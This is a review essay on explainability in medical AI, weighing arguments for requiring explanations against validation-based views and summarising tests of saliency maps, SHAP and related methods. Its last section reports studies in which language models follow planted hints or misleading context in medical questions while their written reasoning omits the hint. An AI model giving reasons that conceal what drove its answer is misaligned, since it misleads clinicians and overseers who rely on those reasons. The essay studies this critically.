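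| LIME | Short list of weighted inputs or image patches | Risk scores, text records | The simple imitation may not match the model |
| SHAP | Scores that add up to the difference from an average prediction | Risk scores from patient records | Hides interactions; common shortcuts in the calculation assume independent inputs |
| Similar-case retrieval | Earlier images with known diagnoses | Skin lesions | The network's idea of similarity may not be medical |
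| Counterfactual image | Altered image that changes the output | X-rays and other scans | The changes may be unrealistic or mixed together |
| Additive model | One graph for each input | Risk scores | Hard to read with many inputs or interactions |
| Prototype network | Matching patches from training images | Fetal ultrasound | Does not reveal in what respect patches are alike |
| Concept bottleneck | Scores for named findings, then a diagnosis | X-rays | Needs labelled concepts, which may conceal shortcuts |
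| Two-stage system | Outlines or measurements, then a diagnosis | Skin lesions, organ scans | In looser designs, the diagnosis may rest on something else |
| Written rationale | Paragraph of reasons | Skin diagnosis, draft reports | Can argue fluently for a wrong answer |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Written steps before the answer | Diagnostic questions | The steps may omit what influenced the answer |
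| Cited sources | Answer with references | Questions about treatment | A real source may not support the claim or fit the patient |
| Sparse autoencoder | List of features with suggested names | Finding faults in foundation models | Many features are unclear and may change after retraining |

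## The arguments for and against requiring explanation

Every explanation method leaves something out, so if medical AI had to be explainable, hospitals would have to accept imperfect explanations or give up some accurate models. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, reduces the dispute to two claims. According to the Validation View, a clinician may use a black box's output if the black box has passed the safety and reliability tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices. According to the Explanation View, she may use the output only if she gets a post hoc explanation of why the model produced it.

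These claims conflict when a well-tested device offers no explanation, but both could be false. Besides good test results, a hospital may need continued monitoring rather than an explanation. A rule could also require interpretable models instead of post hoc explanations, and several of the best-known objections apply only to post hoc explanations.

### Tested reliability and the drug analogy

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made an influential case against requiring explanation. He argued that medicine accepts treatments on good evidence that they work, even when nobody knows how, and should accept black boxes on the same terms because tests can provide the same kind of evidence for them. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) recounts his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and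 they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although it is still uncertain why it works. London adds that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false.

McCoy and colleagues argued in 2021 that machine learning can be part of evidence-based medicine without being explainable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews the arguments in 34 publications and reaches the same conclusion. It points out that about half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, and that by some estimates up to two-thirds of patients have at least one symptom that gets no biomedical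 explanation. A doctor can appraise a black-box model much as she appraises a drug trial, by asking whether the test group included patients like hers.

Cinà and colleagues reply that testing a model doesn't rule out explaining it. They also think it's unwise to start many trials of tools that nobody understands, because trials are slow and expensive and often enrol unrepresentative patients. This is a good reason for developers to examine a model before a trial, but it doesn't show that the model still needs to be explained to doctors after it has passed.

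The comparison with drugs has other weaknesses. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues note that aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. An algorithm that stays the same can also become unreliable if its surroundings change. They imagine a model that has learned that cancers are more severe in an area with a toxic factory. When a scan from that area is ambiguous, the model rightly favours a serious diagnosis. Five years later the factory closes, but the model still favours serious diagnoses there, and some patients have unnecessary surgery.

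A trial from before the closure would not reveal this problem, so the example counts against relying on old test results. Whether it supports requiring explanations is less clear. A feature attribution might show that the patient's address had raised the score, and a local doctor who knew about the factory could then discount it. But regular retesting on recent patients could also reveal the problem, and London wants hospitals to keep auditing models as conditions change. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would expose the overtreatment, which is an argument for more testing.

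Many devices also lack the evidence that the analogy assumes. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) observe in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that most AI devices on the American market only had to show substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. London's argument can't justify using a device that nobody has tested properly. Babic and colleagues conclude that regulators should ask for more trials, at least for riskier devices, and worry less about explanations.

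A drug acts on the body, whereas a model gives advice that doctors have to weigh against everything else they know. Cinà and colleagues therefore prefer to compare AI with a radiography machine, which only specialists may operate because they need to control the ways it can fail. That comparison suits advisory software better, but a hospital could teach doctors where a model tends to fail without explaining individual outputs. Researchers could test whether explanations add protection by providing them at only some of a group of hospitals that all retest their models, then comparing how quickly doctors with and without explanations notice a decline in a model's performance.

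### Trust in a reliable process

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) make the more philosophical argument that trust in a black box must rest on something other than explanations. The program that produces the explanations may itself be too complex to follow, and it may leave out variables that matter to the black box. A doctor who trusts the black box because of this program then needs a reason to trust the program.

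Their alternative is computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. If a system that calculates chemotherapy doses has proved reliable, she may believe its next dose without seeing how it arrived at it. Evidence of reliability can come from several sources:

- comparisons of the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data
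- checks on whether a result reflects real features of the problem or a quirk of the model
- the record of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts

The formal definition is weak because it only makes the next results more likely to be trustworthy if they come from a reliable system than if they come from an unreliable one that has been lucky so far. It sets no minimum for chemotherapy or any other use. The argument about P, the program that explains model A, is also weaker than it seems. If a good record can justify trust in an opaque model, it can also justify trust in an opaque explanation program, provided that someone has tested whether P describes A correctly. A points-based risk score doesn't need a separate explanation program.

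Véliz and colleagues find Durán and Jongsma's paper unclear on whether reliability is enough. Durán and Jongsma write that their approach does not require transparency, meaning insight into a model's inner workings, but elsewhere they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. If transparency is necessary, their position is much closer to their opponents'.

They do not think that a justified belief is enough to justify a treatment. In their example, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups put safety first and may accept the estimate, but they disagree about which risk to take. Explaining how the algorithm reached its estimate would probably not settle that disagreement.

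### Whether explanations help with a single patient

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, dispute the practical case for requiring explanations. Supporters expect explanations to earn clinicians' trust, make decisions transparent and reduce bias. Ghassemi and colleagues argue that current methods are unlikely to achieve this for decisions about individual patients. Holm notes that a heat map doesn't show what mattered in the coloured area, so doctors tend to assume that the model used whatever they find important there. The same methods may still help people who study a model's general behaviour. For individual decisions, Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on thorough validation in as many different populations as possible.

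Cinà and colleagues accept much of this objection for images but not for health records. If an explanation attributes a low risk score to blood results that the doctor finds worrying, she has a specific reason to doubt the score. The objection is therefore stronger against heat maps than against feature attributions, which have their own faults.

Babic and colleagues say that post hoc explanations provide "ersatz understanding". The explanations may be unfaithful to the model, so a clinician can believe she understands it better than she does, which could make her overconfident. Changing a few pixels in an image may also produce a very different explanation. Babic and colleagues would still let researchers use such methods to generate testable ideas, but they object to regulators making explanations a condition of sale.

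The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin says that post hoc explanations must be wrong. Her reasoning, quoted in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025), is that a completely faithful explanation would be equal to the original model, and then nobody would need the original. This shows that a simpler explanation must leave something out, but not that everything in it is false. For example, "This patient would have been below the alarm threshold with a lactate of 1.8" can be exactly true even though it describes very little of the calculation.

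Holm compares explanations with the ideal gas law, a simplified model that helps people understand real gases. The law ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them, yet it correctly predicts that the pressure in a sealed container rises as the gas warms. The comparison shows that a simplification can explain. But physicists know the pressures and temperatures at which the gas law breaks down, while doctors have no such guide to the limits of a heat map. Holm concedes that the real challenge is to produce explanations that meet the standards of validated scientific models.

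In their 2025 defence, Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring make the more practical claim that explanations can provide functional understanding, the ability to predict how an output would change if the inputs changed. They cite an experiment in which explanations improved this ability and a reader study in which heat maps helped radiologists. They also point out that people rely on human experts whose explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements. But a doctor can ask a colleague further questions and learn over the years whose explanations to take seriously.

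They argue that much of the dispute comes from treating the black box problem as one problem with one solution, which they call the "silver bullet" thesis. They separate at least three ethical problems. A clinician may not be justified in accepting an output that she doesn't understand. She may fail to notice that bias or a spurious pattern has distorted it. And she may have no rational way to settle a disagreement with the machine. Information about reliability can do a lot to justify accepting an output but may be of little use in a disagreement. A feature attribution may help with a disagreement but miss a bias.

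This is a convincing argument against dismissing post hoc explanations altogether, but a poor reason to require them everywhere. If their value depends on the problem, a regulator would first have to say which problem an explanation should solve. Experiments should also measure functional understanding separately from whether clinicians reject wrong advice, since a clinician could learn to predict a model's outputs and still not know when they are wrong.

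### When the doctor and the machine disagree

Probably the best argument for explanations at the bedside is that they help a doctor when she disagrees with a model. If she disagrees with a colleague, she can ask for the colleague's reasons and compare them with her own. Without an explanation, she can't do this with a model and can only accept or ignore its output.

To see how much reasons could be worth, suppose, as before, that an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and the doctor alone is right in 70. The question has a yes-or-no answer, and the AI and the doctor make their mistakes independently.

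| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 56 | 14 |
| Doctor wrong | 24 | 6 |

The doctor and the AI disagree in 38 of the 100 cases, and the AI is right in 24 of those. If the doctor knows only the two success rates, she does best by always siding with the AI. She then gets 80 cases right, but her own opinion has made no difference. If the AI's reasons let her settle every disagreement correctly, she would get 94 right, which is 14 more. Realistic reasons would add fewer. If the same cases are hard for both of them, they disagree less often and there is less to gain.

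Other things besides an explanation could help a doctor decide when to overrule a model. She may have information that the model lacks. CheXNet, for example, wasn't given patients' histories, so a doctor who knows that a shadow on the lung is an old scar has a good reason to overrule it. To use that reason, she needs to know what information the model receives, which is a matter of transparency. She could also use a well-tested estimate of the model's confidence to see which outputs to doubt.

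Blackman and Veerapen, discussing treatment advice, pose a dilemma for those who want more explanation. A clinician with other relevant knowledge can weigh the output without an explanation, while a clinician with none can't judge the explanation either. But many doctors fall between these two cases. A junior doctor who couldn't diagnose a rare lung disease on her own might still see that the area highlighted by the explanation lies outside the lung.

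Reader studies could settle the matter if researchers counted the disagreements separately. One group of doctors would get explanations, while another would get only the model's confidence and a list of its inputs. If the first group didn't resolve more disagreements correctly, this argument would be much weaker.

### Consent, contestability and liability

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision-making*, Bjerring and Busch (2020) argue from informed consent that black-box medicine conflicts with the ideal of a patient and doctor deciding together on the basis of shared information. The doctor can't share the reasons for a black box's advice because she doesn't have them. Holm relays their example of an AI that ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her about the side effects and the system's accuracy, but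 not why the system ranks this operation above the alternatives.

Blackman and Veerapen answer that patients already consent to treatment when doctors don't know the cause of an illness, or have diagnosed it only by ruling out everything else. A doctor who uses a black box along with other evidence can still explain her own reasons for recommending a treatment. This reply works well when other tests support the diagnosis, but less well for the breast cancer patient if the ranking is the main reason to choose the more drastic operation.

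Part of her difficulty may have nothing to do with opacity. Véliz and colleagues worry that an algorithm's advice can conceal judgements about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. Durán and Jongsma reply that the remedy is to give patients a choice. A system could list several suitable treatments, and the doctor could discuss their risks with the patient's priorities in mind. If a ranking puts survival above everything else, the manufacturer can disclose that once for all patients, which a heat map wouldn't reveal. Studies could test whether patients who receive an explanation as well as this disclosure understand their options better, or make choices that fit their stated priorities more closely, than patients who receive only the disclosure.

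The argument from contestability is stronger when a system decides who gets something scarce. Babic and colleagues imagine a model whose predictions of kidney damage determine who gets one of a few dialysis machines. Patients who don't get one should be able to see what rule applied to them and whether the hospital applied it correctly. An approximate explanation is not enough, because the patient might be contesting reasons that aren't the real ones. Babic and colleagues otherwise oppose requiring explanation, but here they would use an interpretable model even if it were less accurate.

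Blackman and Veerapen find the case against black boxes compelling when the system is autonomous, because patients need to be able to understand and appeal a decision. They don't find it convincing when a person makes the decision and uses the black box as one source of advice. They complain that many writers argue against automated decisions and then apply their conclusion to all medical AI.

The distinction is useful but hard to apply. If a doctor signs off 200 recommendations a day and changes none of them, the system may not be advisory in any real sense. Hospitals could measure how often clinicians override the system, and whether they do so more often when it is wrong. A low override rate wouldn't prove that clinicians were approving recommendations without checking them, since the advice might be good. But if they rarely caught known errors, they would not be providing the protection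 that Blackman and Veerapen rely on.

A related argument starts from democratic legitimacy. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure holds that black boxes can't meet the standard of public reason, which requires institutions to justify important decisions in terms that citizens can accept. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, replies that, at least for lower-risk tools, a public agency can give such a justification by showing that it has checked a tool's accuracy and safety. This is plausible when the decision is whether to allow a diagnostic aid to be sold, but the dialysis patient already knows that the hospital tested the system and wants to know why she lost.

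Supporters of explanations also argue that a doctor may be liable whether she follows advice or rejects it, and can't easily defend either choice if she doesn't know the basis of the advice. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners without fully understanding them. Blackman and Veerapen reject that comparison because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics. They prefer a comparison with clinical guidelines, which doctors weigh but don't have to follow. Yet a guideline usually comes with written reasons and a grade for the evidence, which a black box lacks.

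In their view, a doctor's liability should depend on whether her decision process was reasonable, because good decisions can still turn out badly. An explanation might be part of a reasonable process, but it could also mislead an investigation. Babic and colleagues warn that a device may contain several black boxes, so investigators would have to piece together several approximate explanations to find the cause of a mistake. Court rulings will eventually show how much weight judges give to explanations. Until then, researchers could show mock jurors the same medical error, with and without an explanation on the doctor's screen, and compare their verdicts.

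### Finding bias

Another argument is that explanations are necessary because opacity hides biases that can harm whole groups of patients. Da Silva answers that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding bias. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in an algorithm that was not explainable. Auditors can often discover bias by comparing a model's errors or patients' outcomes across groups. An explanation may list a patient's postcode as an influence without revealing that the postcode stands in for ethnicity.

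Explanations may still help to detect bias, because a comparison across groups can detect only differences that someone thought to look for, and it needs enough patients in each group. Cinà and colleagues suggest that clinicians who see odd reasons for individual predictions could report them and so expose a wider fault. An explanation may also help a developer work out why a model fails for one group. Blackman and Veerapen caution that poor data can bias an explainable model just as easily as a black box. To test whether explanations help, researchers have to plant a known bias and compare how often audits and explanations reveal it.

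### Interpretable models and the cost in accuracy

Rudin argues for using interpretable models rather than improving post hoc explanations. She says that post hoc explanations can mislead, that interpretable models can often predict just as well as black boxes, and that nobody should therefore use a black box for high-stakes decisions without first showing that no interpretable model is as accurate. Interpretable models avoid the charge of ersatz understanding, because the reasons a person reads are the ones the model uses. The weak point of her argument is the claim about accuracy. DARPA, the American defence research agency, took the opposite view in 2016, writing of an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability.

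For tables of measurements, the evidence favours Rudin. The readable stroke model that Cinà and colleagues cite matches the most accurate machine-learning algorithms. Each input in such data means something, so a complex network may find little that a simple model misses. Babic and colleagues also accept that complex models don't particularly outperform simple ones on fairly structured data with meaningful features. Rudin adds that developers who can read a model notice and correct problems in their data, which makes the next version more accurate.

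Babic and colleagues expect interpretable models to be less accurate on images and genetic sequences, because the useful patterns there involve complicated combinations of thousands of inputs. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard report that Rudin and Joanna Radin cite several image studies in which researchers made a network more interpretable without losing much accuracy. Some of these networks use prototypes, like the fetal ultrasound model, and are only partly readable. The results therefore show that partly readable image models can be accurate, but not that fully readable ones can.

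In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026), studies that included some form of explainability scored an average of 0.916 on a measure of how well the model's outline of a tumour matched the correct one, against 0.891 for the others. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.498). More importantly, the comparison is almost irrelevant to whether interpretable models are less accurate, because most of the explainable models used Grad-CAM, which leaves the finished network unchanged and so can't reduce its accuracy.

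Blackman and Veerapen try to settle the question with mathematics. Let A be the set of all algorithms that could do a task, E the subset that people can understand, and P(a) the performance of algorithm a. Then

max P(a) over E ≤ max P(a) over A

because the best member of a subset can't be better than the best member of the whole set. A requirement to choose from E therefore never improves the best possible performance, and it may reduce it.

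This is correct, but the loss may be zero, and developers cannot compare all possible algorithms. They have limited data and time, and restricting their choice of models can help them avoid ones that fit the training data too closely. Blackman and Veerapen accept that a particular explainable model may beat a particular black box, but note that developers have other ways to prevent overfitting. The inequality also doesn't measure how well doctors perform with each model. The useful test for any given task is to have skilled teams try hard to build both kinds of model and then compare them on the same outside patients.

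If the interpretable model is less accurate, London thinks that choosing it needs a specific justification, because worse predictions can lead to deaths. Without concrete evidence of offsetting benefits, he writes, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that a blanket preference for the more accurate model could be lethal too, because patients benefit only if clinicians use a model and interpret it well. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. Experts and people who find the system opaque are especially prone to this.

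Suppose a doctor alone is right in 75% of cases. A black box is right in 90%, but she follows it in only 40% of cases. An interpretable model is right in 86%, and she follows it in 80%. If she follows each model without regard to whether it is right, her accuracy is

black box: 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 75 = 81.0%

interpretable model: 0.8 × 86 + 0.2 × 75 = 83.8%

In this example, the less accurate model gives the better result unless the clinician follows the black box in more than about 59% of cases. Training might get her past that level. Babic and colleagues suggest letting clinicians vary the inputs and watch the output change, since there is growing evidence that interaction reduces algorithm aversion. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard have shown that a less accurate model can be better for patients, but not how often it is.

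Clinicians' preferences can't settle that question, because a doctor may follow an interpretable model more readily without getting better at spotting its mistakes. The most direct evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned clinics to the more accurate black box or the interpretable model and then compared patients' health. Even simpler trials are rare. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) finds that few researchers have tested prospectively whether explainability reduces errors or improves treatment decisions.

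## Computer tests of the explanations

Researchers can test some of the disputed claims about explanations without involving clinicians. They change something, such as a model's weights, its training data or the wording of a question, and check whether the explanation changes as it should.

### Scrambling the model

If a heat map describes what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. After each step, they made new heat maps and compared them with the originals. In a second test, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its heat maps should differ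 from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced almost the same picture when all the weights were random. The combination of the two methods, which Selvaraju and colleagues had used to bring out a tiger cat's stripes, did the same. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training. Such a map would follow the anatomy neatly even if the network had learned nothing, so a doctor might trust it for a reason unrelated to what the network had learned.

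Integrated gradients had mixed results. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had scrambled many layers, although the positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals. The outline remains because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Suppose a model multiplies the brightness of two pixels by its weights and adds the results. The pixels have a brightness of 10 and 0.1, and the baseline is black. Trained weights of 2 and 3 give scores of 20 and 0.3, while random weights of −1 and 5 give scores of −10 and 0.5. Ignoring the signs, the bright pixel has by far the larger score in both cases, so a map that leaves out the signs looks much the same.

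Those experiments used everyday photographs and small images of digits and clothing. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) randomised the weights of networks that read chest X-rays. Grad-CAM passed again, but this time guided backpropagation passed too. The difference may be due to the pass mark, which required a map to resemble the original map less than the maps of two randomly chosen X-rays resembled each other. Chest X-rays look alike, so this may be an easy standard to meet. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) cautions that results can depend on how researchers randomise the weights.

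Grad-CAM has continued to do well. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested it on a 121-layer network of the same design as CheXNet and on a vision transformer. Scrambling only the last layer left almost no correlation between the old and new maps (0.03 and −0.13). This result shows that the map depends on the weights, but not that the map describes their effect correctly. A program that used the weights to generate a random pattern of colours would also pass the test.

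### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

Other tests check whether the heat map highlights the disease. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared heat maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. They tested seven methods on ten common conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that Grad-CAM did best but still fell short of a human benchmark. Saporta and colleagues found that the gap was largest for small abnormalities and those with complex shapes. Grad-CAM located the disease better when the model was more confident.

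Chapagai and colleagues tested their newer networks on the same benchmark. Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of 520 findings with the 121-layer network and for 38.1% with the vision transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark a single point, hit the outline 88.8% of the time. Results varied widely between findings. With the 121-layer network, Grad-CAM hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts in images from the hospital that supplied the training images, but only 5.3% of cases of thickened lung lining in images from Vietnam.

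An enlarged heart is big and always in roughly the same place, so a map can highlight it without being very informative. Arun and colleagues checked for this by averaging the radiologists' outlines from earlier patients into one fixed map and using it for every new patient. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, which are higher when a map covers more of the abnormal pixels and lower when it colours others.

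| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of eight heat-map methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Same average map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat-map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that did significantly better than the fixed map, which does not depend on the patient's X-ray. But XRAI failed the scrambling test, because its maps changed too little when the network's weights were random. A map can therefore highlight the disease for reasons that have little to do with what the network has learned. Arun and colleagues recommend locating abnormalities with a network trained for that purpose.

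Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of five radiologists in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* and got a more favourable result. On one measure, Grad-CAM maps matched where a radiologist looked about as well as the radiologists matched one another, but the resemblance is only in location.

A low overlap score can result from a fault in the model, a fault in the explanation method or an unsuitable outline, and the score alone can't show which. Suppose a network recognises collapsed lungs by the drainage tubes that doctors insert to treat them. A faithful heat map would colour the tube and score low, although it would have exposed a serious fault in the model, while an unfaithful map that coloured the collapsed lung would score high and hide the fault. If the network does respond to the lung, a low score may mean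 that the method failed to show this. The outline may also be the wrong standard, since radiologists mark the whole abnormality while a network may need only its edge.

### Whether a heat map warns of a wrong output

A hospital could use heat maps without knowing whether they are faithful if odd-looking maps tended to accompany wrong outputs. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether they did. They trained their two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, each about one possible finding on one X-ray. Between 47% and 66% of the findings a network reported were false alarms, depending on the site and the network.

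The researchers measured how far each heat map concentrated on the chest:

E = (share of the map's colour inside the chest) / (share of the image inside the chest)

If 90% of the colour falls inside a chest that fills 60% of the image, E is 1.5. Colour spread evenly over the whole image gives an E of 1. For the 121-layer network, the median E was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct findings and false alarms.

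They then calculated how often a correct finding had a higher E than a false alarm, where guessing would give 0.5. For the 121-layer network, E scored 0.484 at the training hospital and the network's own confidence scored 0.646. In Hanoi, E scored 0.618 and confidence 0.685. Adding E to an error detector based on confidence made it slightly worse in Hanoi. At the same confidence, findings whose maps focused more on the chest had been wrong slightly more often at the training hospital, but were right more often in Hanoi. If the hospital sets up the detector before moving the model, the statistics rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 from adding E, for either network at any site.

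In Hanoi, 56.6% of the 121-layer network's reported findings were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced the share that were wrong to 42.1%, while keeping only the half with the highest E reduced it to 50.3%.

A little algebra helps to explain why the map adds so little. In a network like CheXNet, the last step averages each feature map and adds up the averages, each multiplied by a weight:

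y = b + (1/Z) Σₖ wₖ Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

As before, y is the class score, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at one position and Z is the number of positions. The weight of map k is wₖ, and b is a constant. Apart from a constant factor, the Grad-CAM map before it drops negative values is M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j). Adding up M over the whole image gives

Σᵢⱼ M(i, j) = Z(y − b)

The map's total is the class score in another form, so the map adds only the location of the evidence. A confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence, which is usually in the chest too.

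E is a crude measure. It ignores whether the colour lies over the wrong part of the lung, which a radiologist might notice. Chapagai and colleagues did not test the maps with radiologists, so their results are stronger evidence against automatic checks of this kind than against showing heat maps to doctors.

### Disagreement between methods

Different methods often explain the same output differently. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, cite a survey in which 84% of practitioners had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Chapagai and colleagues found that which methods agree depends on the network. For the 121-layer network, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed well on how much of the evidence lay in the chest, while LIME agreed only weakly with either. For the vision transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly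 well, and Grad-CAM differed from both.

Explanations can also change when a developer retrains a model. Arun and colleagues trained the same network twice from different random starting points and compared the heat maps for the same X-rays. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity for collapsed lungs ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the heat-map method. Two networks trained to outline the collapsed lung scored 0.98.

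Elangovan and Ting measured how much the maps change during fine-tuning, the process of adapting a network trained on general images to a medical task. They first trained only the final part of three networks on chest X-rays, then adjusted the earlier layers as well. To prevent changes in accuracy from affecting the comparison, they used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly before and after the adjustment. They divided the area coloured in both the old and new maps by the area coloured in either, so a score of 1 means no change. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, the methods in the table, are variants of Grad-CAM.

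| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The maps moved even though the answers stayed correct. This doesn't prove that the maps are unfaithful, because fine-tuning changes the weights and a network may have begun to use other parts of the image. A bigger problem is that InceptionV3 looks the most stable with LayerCAM but DenseNet201 does with Grad-CAM++, so a manufacturer could report whichever method made its product look steadier. Elangovan and Ting want regulatory submissions to specify the method, which seems a reasonable minimum.

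One common way to try to test which of two conflicting maps is right is to reveal the image bit by bit, starting with the areas that each map ranks highest, and measure how quickly the model's prediction recovers. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) tried this on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, worse than the 0.683 for a random mask, while a variant of integrated gradients scored 0.735. But another measure and the researchers' own inspection favoured Grad-CAM and similar methods, so the researchers advise caution with the first measure. Part of the problem may be that a half-revealed X-ray is unlike anything in the training data, which could itself affect the model's prediction.

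### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can get around some of these difficulties by building a model with a known fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added artificial marks to training images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on the marks. They then tested whether explanations would reveal this reliance to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were feature attributions, scores for the influence of named concepts, and rankings of the training images that most influenced an output.

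A developer who already suspects that a model relies on a shortcut, such as hospital markers, can test for it without an explanation method by covering the markers and checking whether the outputs change. Explanations would be most valuable for finding faults that nobody has thought of, but the researchers concluded that the methods may be ineffective for these.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that feature attributions can point to a shortcut when the model doesn't use it. Such false alarms make true warnings less useful. Suppose one model in ten relies on a hospital marker, and a method highlights the marker in 60% of the models that use it and 50% of those that don't. When the method highlights the marker, the chance that the model relies on it rises only from 10% to about 12%.

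In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that some post hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. A hospital cannot learn from either study how often a method would expose a natural shortcut, which might be less conspicuous than an artificial mark or have no single location in the image.

Schirris and colleagues have since proposed treating the conclusions that people draw from explanations as hypotheses to test. Besides their informal tests on the colorectal cancer model, they tried an automatic one. OpenAI's GPT-4o described 132 small tissue images, then used each description, together with a proposed explanation, to predict whether the cancer model's score would be high or low.

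The detailed explanation from earlier analyses scored 0.62, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A crude explanation, that tumour cells raise the model's output and immune cells lower it, also scored 0.62. An absurd explanation about cows and camels scored 0.55, and the reverse of the crude explanation scored 0.38. For the 29 images with the most extreme outputs, the detailed and crude explanations scored 0.79 and 0.77. Schirris and colleagues could therefore tell a sensible explanation from an absurd one, but not whether the extra detail was true. GPT-4o's mistakes in describing tissue may have hidden a difference between the detailed and crude explanations.

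### Whether a language model's reasons moved its answer

Written reasons need different tests because they can be medically correct but unrelated to how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought: each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the text must disclose every critical influence, and the reasoning should be sound. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved chain of thought. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 relied on the written steps as an account of the model's actual reasoning.

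Researchers usually test disclosure by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who arranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position in new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave detailed reasons that never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

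Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran similar tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. The position of the right answer no longer had much effect. But when the prompt contained a hint naming a wrong option, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it about half the time but followed it as readily as the others.

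In practice, a misleading hint might be an old misdiagnosis that staff have copied from one note to the next. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added a misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions, either a made-up clinical claim supporting a wrong answer or a bare assertion that the wrong answer was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the planted answer 21% of the time after the made-up claim and 49% of the time after the assertion. Two models with openly available weights were more easily misled, and they also chose the planted answer more often after the assertion than after the claim.

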